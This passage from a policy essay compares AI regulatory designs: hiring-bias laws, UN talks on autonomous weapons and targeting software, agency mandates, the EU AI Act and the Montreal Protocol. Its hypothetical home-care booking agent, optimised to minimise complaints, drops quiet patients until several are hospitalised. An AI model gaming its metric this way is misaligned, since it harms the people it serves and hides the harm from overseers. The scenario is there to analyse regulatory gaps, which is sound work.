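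Other harms do not involve decisions about individuals. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, two former AI company researchers warned about misaligned AI, and one said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of it, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A hiring law cannot reasonably be faulted for omitting that risk. But Levine, whose department is responsible for Local Law 144, spoke at the same hearing, and he will have to divide his staff's time among any other risks the city decides to address.

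### Whether evidence or pressure drove the changes

Colorado's legislators had no evidence that algorithmic discrimination had become less of a problem. Their law had never taken effect, so it had produced no assessments or reports for them to learn from. They had full authority to change the law, and they did so because of objections to its cost and scope, a lawsuit and an approaching deadline.

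The lawsuit's influence is harder to judge. Attempts to revise the law began almost two years before xAI sued, and the replacement had support from both parties. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both the original law and its replacement, which suggests that the new law was not simply a victory for the other side. But legislators had failed for two years to agree on anything except a delay, then passed a new law about two weeks after the court order. The end of the legislative session would also have put pressure on them to act. The lawsuit probably determined when they reached agreement, and it may have weakened the bargaining position of those who wanted to keep the duty of care.

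Some other states have taken different approaches. Illinois made it a civil rights violation from January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, but officials have postponed the detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, due to take effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test even though no rule requires it.

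New York City kept its law, though its officials were not strongly committed to it. They received very few complaints, partly because of problems with their own hotline, and didn't use the experts they had. Wright and colleagues' study was public by 2024, and the comptroller's audit presented similar evidence that the department had to answer. The department can change the narrow definition of covered tools without the City Council, because it wrote the definition's three tests itself. But DLA Piper's list of the department's promises covers only complaints, training and inspections, and none of those promises would change which tools the law covers.

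## Autonomous weapons talks and software that recommends targets

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed weapons that find and attack targets without a human decision. Over the same period, armies have adopted software that proposes targets for a person to approve, but the talks leave out most of these systems. New York City's bias audit rule has a similar gap, because an employer can avoid an audit by leaving enough of the hiring decision to a person, even if software does most of the sorting.

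### A treaty that needs everyone's agreement

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework with five protocols, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. But this structure encourages them to regulate physical weapons one kind at a time, so it is a poor fit for software that recommends people to target.

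The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Russia has also used this power over procedure. At the 2024 annual meeting, it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless other states limited observers' role, so the parties met informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

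States held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts had to decide which kinds of automation to discuss, because modern weapons also automate uncontroversial tasks such as navigation and fault checks. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces the answer to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. In 2014 the ICRC proposed concentrating on a weapon's "critical functions", which it soon narrowed to selecting and attacking targets.

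This was a good way to separate worrying automation from harmless automation. It also put the founding theory on the agenda, because it treated the danger as beginning where human decisions ended. In 2021 the group's chair concluded from this that a weapon with autonomy only in other functions "cannot be characterized" as autonomous.

### What the working definition covers

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both work on a text described that way.

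The group's June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and integrated technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the operator. The final report in September took the same approach. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

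The definition excludes a weapon if the people behind the attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, themselves. In the discussion recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called this exclusion a loophole because an operator's judgment about a target becomes more outdated the longer a weapon stays in the field. In den Bosch addressed part of this concern by stating that the exclusion does not cover a broad category of targets within which the system makes its own choices.

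| Attack | Who settles on the individual target | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A Harpy munition searches an area and attacks any radar that matches its library of enemy signals | The weapon | Yes |
| An officer picks one radar and fires a missile that homes in on it | The officer | No |
| Software proposes a suspected fighter, an officer approves, and a pilot bombs the house | Formally, the officer | No |
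| Software proposes a suspected fighter, an officer approves, and a drone finds and attacks that person by itself | Formally, the officer | Probably not |

Targeting software is outside the definition partly because it applies no force. Sari found that every wording proposed to the group had made the attack itself a requirement. The other reason, that a person approves the target, is weaker. An officer who studies the evidence and agrees with the software has clearly determined the target, but it is much less clear that an officer who works through a list at one name every twenty seconds has done so. The definition sets no minimum amount of thought, so an army could argue that any approval keeps the last attack in the table out of scope.

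*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses another case that is hard to classify, "last mile targeting", in which a drone that loses contact with its operator finishes the attack alone. The drone looks much like a homing missile if the operator had already chosen the target, but like an autonomous weapon if it has to find another target.

### Decision-support systems in use

A *decision-support system* is military software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Sari describes several. The American programme Project Maven detects and tracks objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora, or "the Gospel", compares phone, image and location data, for example to check that a suspect's phone is at a particular address. Lattice, from the American company Anduril, merges data from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. Sari concludes that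 armies now use such tools at every stage of targeting, but that no system yet automates the whole process.

The most detailed account of how people use such software came from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender, which the officers said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred, judged about 90% correct, and then authorised wide use. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

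If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one officer could have reviewed the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 isn't a count of wrongful deaths. The 10% error rate also depends on whom the army counted as a militant, and the officers said that definition had changed during the war.

The Israeli military rejected the account, telling the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then published a video of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find new Hamas suspects. The video weakens the denial about prediction, but it does not confirm the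 20 seconds or the 10%. The military described its rule for examining targets, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. Comparing the two would require the approval logs, which the military has not published.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the software has spread, but provides little information about how carefully people check its suggestions. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, from the American company Palantir. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, said that his forces were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The most useful figure would be how often the people who approve targets reject a recommendation, but neither case included it.

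### Automation bias

The defence of decision-support software depends on the person who approves the target. That person may be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow its instructions despite contradictory evidence.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Students who had only ordinary instruments, which were always correct, noticed 97% of the relevant events. Students who also had an automated aid noticed 59% of the events that the aid missed. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed the correct reading.

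A more recent experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) is closer to targeting. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or allies, then identified one image and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then gave advice, and participants could change their minds. The advice was random, but when the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their choice in roughly 58% of cases in one version of the experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

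Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) suggest that experience with AI helps, but not steadily. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft using advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore lead people to rely on AI too much.

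None of these experiments tested trained targeting officers in a real war. Such officers might be more sceptical, or more tired and hurried. The nearest real case is from Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the crews had been trained to trust the system's software.

Scale matters as well as accuracy. Suppose that analysts working alone approve 100 targets a month and 15 are mistakes. With software they approve 1,000, of which 10% are mistakes. The error rate has fallen by a third, but the number of mistaken targets has risen from 15 to 100. To get back to 15, reviewers would have to catch 85% of the software's errors, and the experiments give little reason to expect this from people who spend seconds on each case. (The comparison is unfair to the software if the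 extra targets are mostly lawful ones that analysts would have attacked later anyway, or if better information helps a commander avoid civilians.)

In its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS asks states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the idea. But the clause covers only autonomous weapons, which a person may launch without deciding on each target. Automation bias probably matters more when a person reviews hundreds of recommendations, a situation the draft does not address.

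### What states agreed in November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after the chair stopped the clock so delegates could keep working. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final text affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions weapon design, ethics, or whether a system is predictable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but a government made a similar complaint. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate objected to "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute.

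The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The figure is plausible, since Swissinfo put it at nearly 100, as quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Swissinfo also named the United States among the opponents.

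The wording then weakened overnight. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about 2 a.m. that would have had states negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30. On Saturday 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding.

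Løvold's account of the night relies partly on what delegates said in corridors, and Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The Associated Press confirms the main points, including the two-year extension and the lack of any commitment to binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal that year. The ministry is right that states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but each of the 128 parties can still refuse the result.

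### The argument over scope

Critics of the narrow focus think the talks address a rare danger while a common one spreads. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argues that a system may be a problem even under human control, and that autonomy alone does not make it one. A robot that plans its own path is uncontroversial, while a program with no weapon attached can contribute to a wrongful death. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that the rules proposed for autonomous weapons were not designed for modern AI, whose decisions are hard to interpret.

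Nobody has counted how many attacks depend on autonomous weapons and how many on software that recommends targets. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but such weapons have not been widely deployed. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard describes autonomous weapons as already "a battlefield reality" in the Russia-Ukraine war. Even if they are rare today, they may not be by 2028, when the new instrument is due.

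Defenders of the narrow focus reply that the law of war already covers decision-support software. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol. An officer who approves a target recommended by software without checking it may therefore already be breaking the law.

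Treaty supporters who consider existing law enough for decision support have to explain why it is not also enough for autonomous weapons. Russia argues that it is, and told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. Supporters can answer that with decision support, a person with a legal duty sees the individual target before the attack, while with an autonomous weapon nobody does. Sari's analysis supports this answer, because it holds that the duty to verify continues until somebody or something has identified the particular target, which with an autonomous weapon happens after launch.

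The distinction is sound in principle, but it depends on the officer actually checking. "Everything feasible" also gives an army wide discretion when it has a long list and few analysts. Rules such as keeping a record of each approval would help without banning the software. Some of the stronger proposals in Geneva would not help. In August 2026, for example, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, but an army could obey that and still use a program like Lavender to choose which people its pilots bomb.

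The other defence of the narrow focus is that it is the only subject on which states might agree. Efforts with a wider scope have produced little so far. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI that asked only for an exchange of views. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but opposed this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. At a summit on responsible military AI in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration of shared principles, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

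The defenders are probably right that a broader subject would not have been easier to negotiate, but twelve years of talks on a narrow one have been difficult too.

### The veto and the founding theory

The consensus rule is a simpler explanation for the outcome. A clear majority of the parties wanted negotiations, and a few states with large arms industries stopped them. The same thing happened at the previous review conference in 2021. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten some of its controls by majority vote, which the CCW does not allow.

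The veto kept the CCW's parties from agreeing to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, so a group of governments negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it in Ottawa the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. States that want rules on autonomous weapons could take the same route, but probably without those three countries.

The veto explains why there is no treaty, but not why the definition is narrow. States on both sides defined the weapons in their proposals as ones that select and attack targets, so nobody needed to block a broader definition. At most, the consensus rule discouraged states from suggesting one, since each new subject gives opponents another reason to refuse.

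There was evidence that software that recommends targets was also dangerous. The Israeli officers' account was public by April 2024, two and a half years before the review conference, although the military disputed it and no outsider could check it. Campaigners who attended the talks cited the account, and the draft's clause on automation bias shows that delegates knew of the general problem. They learned of it from journalists and researchers. The convention has no system for reporting incidents involving targeting software, and the December draft would only have asked states to investigate incidents with autonomous weapons internally.

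The expert group's mandate covered only lethal autonomous weapons, so it could not have acted on the evidence without a wider one. The review conference could have widened the mandate, but only if all the parties agreed. The group's lack of authority is enough to explain why the new instrument has the same subject as the old talks, even if diplomats had no attachment to that subject.

Governments that wanted to discuss targeting software used another forum, an exchange of views requested by the General Assembly and held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes military targeting as one of the uses that prompted the exchange. Just Security published a proposal to make it a permanent UN process, on the grounds that separate talks scatter effort and lose momentum. The meeting could not adopt rules, and its official product was a summary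 for the next General Assembly.

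## Whether a broader mandate is the remedy

Broadening a regulator's mandate is the obvious remedy if it misses harms because legislators told it to look for only one kind, but the cases so far only partly support the assumption that a single founding theory is the defect. New York City's officials overlooked possible problems in hiring audits even though those problems fell within their theory. California's reporting rule did not capture a loss of control that the law's drafters had feared. A broader mandate would not have corrected either mistake. Where the remedy does apply, a national legislature can adopt it in one vote, while the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons needed the consent of 128 parties.

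### The case for a narrow mandate

Many scholars and officials think each agency should have a narrow core mission and put it first. Lee's *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, an article on American administrative law, attributes the benefits to easier coordination inside the agency. A shared purpose motivates staff, who build expertise in one subject, and managers spend less time balancing goals, which should also speed up decisions.

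Giving a regulator a single job makes it easier to assign blame when something goes wrong. If a body exists only to test models for hacking skill, and it clears a model that criminals then use to rob banks, everyone knows whom to question. The head of a department responsible for hacking, bias, jobs and weapons can say that other priorities came first. Performance on a narrow task is also usually easier to measure.

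Legislators sometimes create a narrow body because a broad one neglected something. Before the 2008 financial crisis, several American bank regulators were also supposed to protect consumers. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) describes how the belief that they had ignored this duty in favour of their main work led Congress to move it to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. About a year later the bureau had a budget of $356 million, all of it for consumer protection. But a single-purpose body is politically exposed, because opponents can attack it without endangering anything else they value. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

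Lee is nevertheless sceptical of the core mission idea. American statutes rarely name a core mission. In practice, an agency's core mission covers only some of its legal duties and tends to stay the same over time. Congress can therefore add a duty that officials accept on paper but treat as peripheral, leaving a gap until a crisis exposes it. The legal scholar Eric Biber made a related argument in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), that agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with their main one. If Lee and Biber are right, adding slow or statistical harms to a misuse regulator's mandate would do little to change its work.

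### What happens to agencies with several goals

Carrigan tested the common belief that conflicting duties cause regulators to fail. The study compared 144 US federal agencies, using ratings that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used only the results score, one of four parts of each rating, so agencies got no credit for good planning alone.

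Carrigan found that agencies that combined regulation with other work met their goals less well, on average, than agencies that only regulated or did not regulate at all, even after he controlled for political leanings, funding and parent departments. Agencies that mixed different kinds of non-regulatory work usually did no worse than others, so the problem seems to come from particular combinations of work.

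Agencies that combined regulatory and non-regulatory work did about equally badly at both. This contradicts the usual explanation for regulatory disasters, in which officials abandon regulation for a task they prefer. The finding is less of a problem for Biber, because regulation may be the favoured task in one agency and the neglected task in another. Carrigan's comparison of regulatory with non-regulatory programmes averages across such agencies, which could hide a good deal of neglect.

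The ratings measured whether a programme met its own goals, so an agency that pursued one goal efficiently could score very well while people came to harm from something else. Carrigan's result is therefore evidence that single-purpose agencies do their assigned jobs better, but it doesn't show whether those are the right jobs.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found, as earlier work had, that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position were less sure how their work related to the agency's priorities, which helps explain the poor results.

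By this distinction, a body that investigates both AI fraud and biased hiring software would face less of this conflict, because both jobs involve restraining people. CAISI's combination is more awkward, because it tests American companies' models and is also supposed to defend those companies against foreign rules. If Carrigan's finding carries over to AI, adding bias to CAISI's duties would be less risky than the combination it already has.

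Splitting an agency can remove a conflict of interest, but it does not correct a mistaken theory of the danger. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible only for safety, but it still neglected small leaks before Three Mile Island.

Splitting an agency's duties also has costs. In the debate over bank regulation after the financial crisis, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker defended its double role as central bank and bank supervisor. Supporters argued that supervising banks gave the Federal Reserve information it needed to set monetary policy. Congress left most supervision with the Federal Reserve and added a vice chairman responsible for it. Carrigan (2012) concluded that combining duties can sometimes be better than dividing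 them, even though agencies with combined duties perform worse on average, because conflicting goals may depend on tasks that need close coordination.

### The same harm under three designs

Suppose a country has a regulator set up to address AI misuse. A home-care company uses an AI agent to book nurses' visits, and managers judge the agent by how few complaints it causes. The agent starts dropping patients who rarely complain. Several end up in hospital, and a nurse who notices the pattern reports it to the regulator. No attacker was involved, and the company did not intend the result.

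If there is only one regulator and its mandate is narrow, its report form probably has a field for who carried out the attack. An official finds no suspect in the report and closes it. A conscientious official might phone the health ministry, but has no duty to, and the harm will not appear in the regulator's statistics.

A single body with a broad mandate would accept the report and open a file. The file would then join a queue with ransomware and deepfake fraud cases, in an office whose investigators mostly came from the police and security firms. The case would most likely stall there, because a case without a suspect is slow to investigate and the office counts arrests in its annual report.

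If there are several narrow bodies with a duty to refer, the misuse regulator must pass the report to whichever body covers the harm, perhaps the one that inspects care companies. Inspectors there would treat injured patients as a central part of their job. But the referral can fail if the first official doesn't recognise that the case should be referred or sends it to the wrong body, or if the right body decides that software is not its responsibility.

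Some invented numbers show how these losses add up. Suppose 100 reports like the nurse's arrive in a year:

| Stage | One narrow body | One broad body | Several bodies with a duty to refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised as a case to handle or refer | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Reached the right body | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Accepted | 0 | 100 | 42 |
| Investigated | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The care inspectors investigate 60% of the cases they accept and the broad body only 25%, yet both finish with 25 investigations because the other bodies lost 58 reports before they got to the inspectors. If the law made the inspectors accept every referral that reached them, they would investigate about 34. If the broad body's staff neglected cases without attackers more badly and investigated only 10, the referral system would lead to far more investigations despite its losses. Nobody has measured these rates for AI regulators,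 so legislators don't have the facts they need to choose between the two designs.

The broad body has a record of the 75 cases it did not investigate, an advantage the totals don't show. A new director could see the backlog and move staff, whereas separate bodies would have almost no record of the 30 reports that nobody recognised. The broad body is also the only one of the three that must open a file on a harm nobody foresaw, since a duty to refer is useless when no other body has the remit.

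It may be sensible to separate reporting from investigation, with one desk that accepts reports of any AI harm and several specialist bodies that investigate them. The desk would need the power to demand answers from those bodies, or reports could go unanswered.

### Several theories in one law

The European Union's AI Act works more like several narrow regimes in one text than like a broad mandate. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted uses by risk. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, which combined the scale theory with the existing theory about uses.

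| Part of the Act | Theory of the danger | Trigger | Main recipient of incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Some uses are unacceptable | The practice, such as social scoring | No separate reporting duty |
| High-risk systems | Faulty or biased AI harms people in sensitive settings | A listed use, such as sorting CVs, or a safety role in a regulated product | National authorities |
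| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Very capable models can do harm at scale | Capability, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | The Commission's AI Office |

(A further group of rules requires transparency, such as the labelling of AI-generated content.)

As with Colorado's chatbot law, legislators can add a new danger to this structure without rewriting the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices. Legislators added the ninth, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, in July 2026 because "nudification" apps had spread since the Act entered into force less than two years earlier. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission can also change some of the Act's lists itself.

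The new prohibition was part of a simplification law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. Its main effect was to delay the rules on high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance rules and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
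| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, and marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
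| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. That seems right for the core duties for high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive, but the law also changed who supervises some systems and who is told about their failures.

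For now, the Act's rules on prohibited practices and general-purpose models apply, but most of its protections against biased or faulty decisions will not take effect for another year or more. A law based on several theories of risk can therefore operate for years on only some of them.

### The care company under the AI Act

The nurse's case shows that each part of the Act has its own theory of risk. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly causes serious harm to someone's health. It does not require an attacker, so the patients' injuries fit it well. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the supplier of the booking agent must report the incident to national authorities only if the agent is a high-risk system. The high-risk list includes some systems that control access to essential services,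 but the supplier could argue that its agent only arranges visits and does not decide who is entitled to care.

Even if that argument fails, the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The reporting duty formally began in August 2026, so it applies to almost nothing for its first 16 months.

If the agent runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the model's developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk incidents (2025) expressly leaves this duty out. The chapter on models is also concerned with much larger events. The legal definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, refers to harms that can spread "at scale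 across the value chain". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the examples are plural, such as "major accidents" and "disruptions of critical sectors". A developer could reasonably conclude that missed visits at one company were a fault in the customer's set-up.

The supplier and the developer could each decide in good faith not to report, for reasons that follow from the theory behind their part of the Act.

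The simplification law added some of the links that a referral system needs. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for many systems whose maker also built the underlying model. It must promptly pass incident reports about high-risk systems in this group to the national authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the patients live. A national authority that suspects a breach by such a system can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say what it intends to do or explain its refusal within four months. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the national authority, which must request them from the company if necessary.

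The four-month deadline is an improvement because it prevents one body from quietly ignoring another. But a national authority's request must identify the provisions the company has allegedly infringed. If the booking agent falls outside every list in the Act, an official who learns about the injured patients may have no provision to cite.

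## How the Montreal Protocol changes its own rules

The home-care company's booking agent may fall outside the AI Act because the Act's lists include nothing like it, so the Act's coverage depends a good deal on how easily officials can change those lists. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the standard example of a regime that keeps its rules up to date. Its parties have adjusted its limits at seven meetings, mostly to tighten them, and amended the treaty at five. In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, said that the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

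### A theory about chlorine and bromine

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then removes ozone in two steps:

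Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, which reaches the stratosphere from the halons in some fire extinguishers, destroys ozone in much the same way.

Governments adopted this theory before the evidence for it was complete. The United Nations (2018) credits the early discoveries, including the ozone hole over Antarctica, with prompting both the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework treaty that set no limits on any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol. But the paper that reported the hole appeared two months after governments had adopted the convention. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet confirmed that chlorine caused the hole. The first version only required developed countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of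 the 1990s and freeze their use of three halons.

### Adjustments and amendments

The treaty included a procedure for strengthening its controls. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment (Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987, consolidated text). Three panels now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

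The parties can respond to these assessments in two ways. An *adjustment* changes the limits or timetable for a chemical the treaty already lists. Under Article 2(9), the Ozone Secretariat must send out any proposal six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN circulates it.

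An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries voted, an adjustment would need 100 votes, but one supported by every developing country and 15 developed ones would fail with 125 because it needed at least 21 from developed countries. Under the 1987 rule, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the two-thirds instead had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the heaviest users something close to a veto. In practice the parties have generally decided by consensus, but a country that holds out knows that the others could outvote it, which is not true in the talks on autonomous weapons. An outvoted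 country can still leave the treaty with a year's notice.

Adding a chemical or a new kind of duty requires an *amendment*. Under Article 9 of the framework treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), two-thirds of the protocol's parties can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

The London meeting of June 1990 used both procedures. Its adjustments, which replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London Amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two solvents, took effect in August 1992. A year later, only 65 parties had ratified it.

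The treaty also pressures countries to ratify its amendments. Parties must ban trade in a controlled chemical with any country that has not accepted the controls on it, so a country that stays out of an amendment can lose its suppliers and customers. The Additional Protocol for nuclear inspections has no such trade rule.

### From a panel's advice to a binding duty

The faster phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) is an example of an adjustment. HCFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. Most of an HCFC breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, but some of its chlorine gets there. The parties added these chemicals to the treaty in 1992, and by 2007 they had agreed to stop using them by 2030 in developed countries and 2040 in developing ones.

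When some parties first suggested a faster timetable around 2001, developing countries strongly opposed it. In 2006 the parties asked the technology panel to study the benefits of an earlier phase-out. According to the EPA's *Leading The Way In Improving Ozone Protection*, the United States submitted a proposal on 14 March 2007, just before the six-month deadline for the September meeting. Five other proposals came from individual countries or small groups.

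The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007) reports that at the September meeting the technology panel recommended speeding up the phase-out of HCFCs, but had not assessed whether the alternatives were cost-effective. Much of the week's bargaining was about money. China, the largest producer and main opponent, got commitments on funding and access to alternatives. Russia said the schedule would be difficult, partly because it could not draw on the treaty's fund, but did not block it. The United States wanted a result on climate outside the UN climate talks, and HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases.

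The parties reached agreement on Friday evening, 21 September. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* brought both final dates forward by ten years, apart from small allowances for servicing old equipment. Developed countries had to cut their use by 75% by 2010. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2013, at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels, and then reduce it in steps. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The HCFC phase-out challenge (3)*, the decision became binding on all parties on 14 May 2008, exactly 14 months after the American proposal. (An adjustment can tighten only controls that a country has already accepted, and 13 of the 191 parties had not yet ratified the amendment that first covered HCFCs.)

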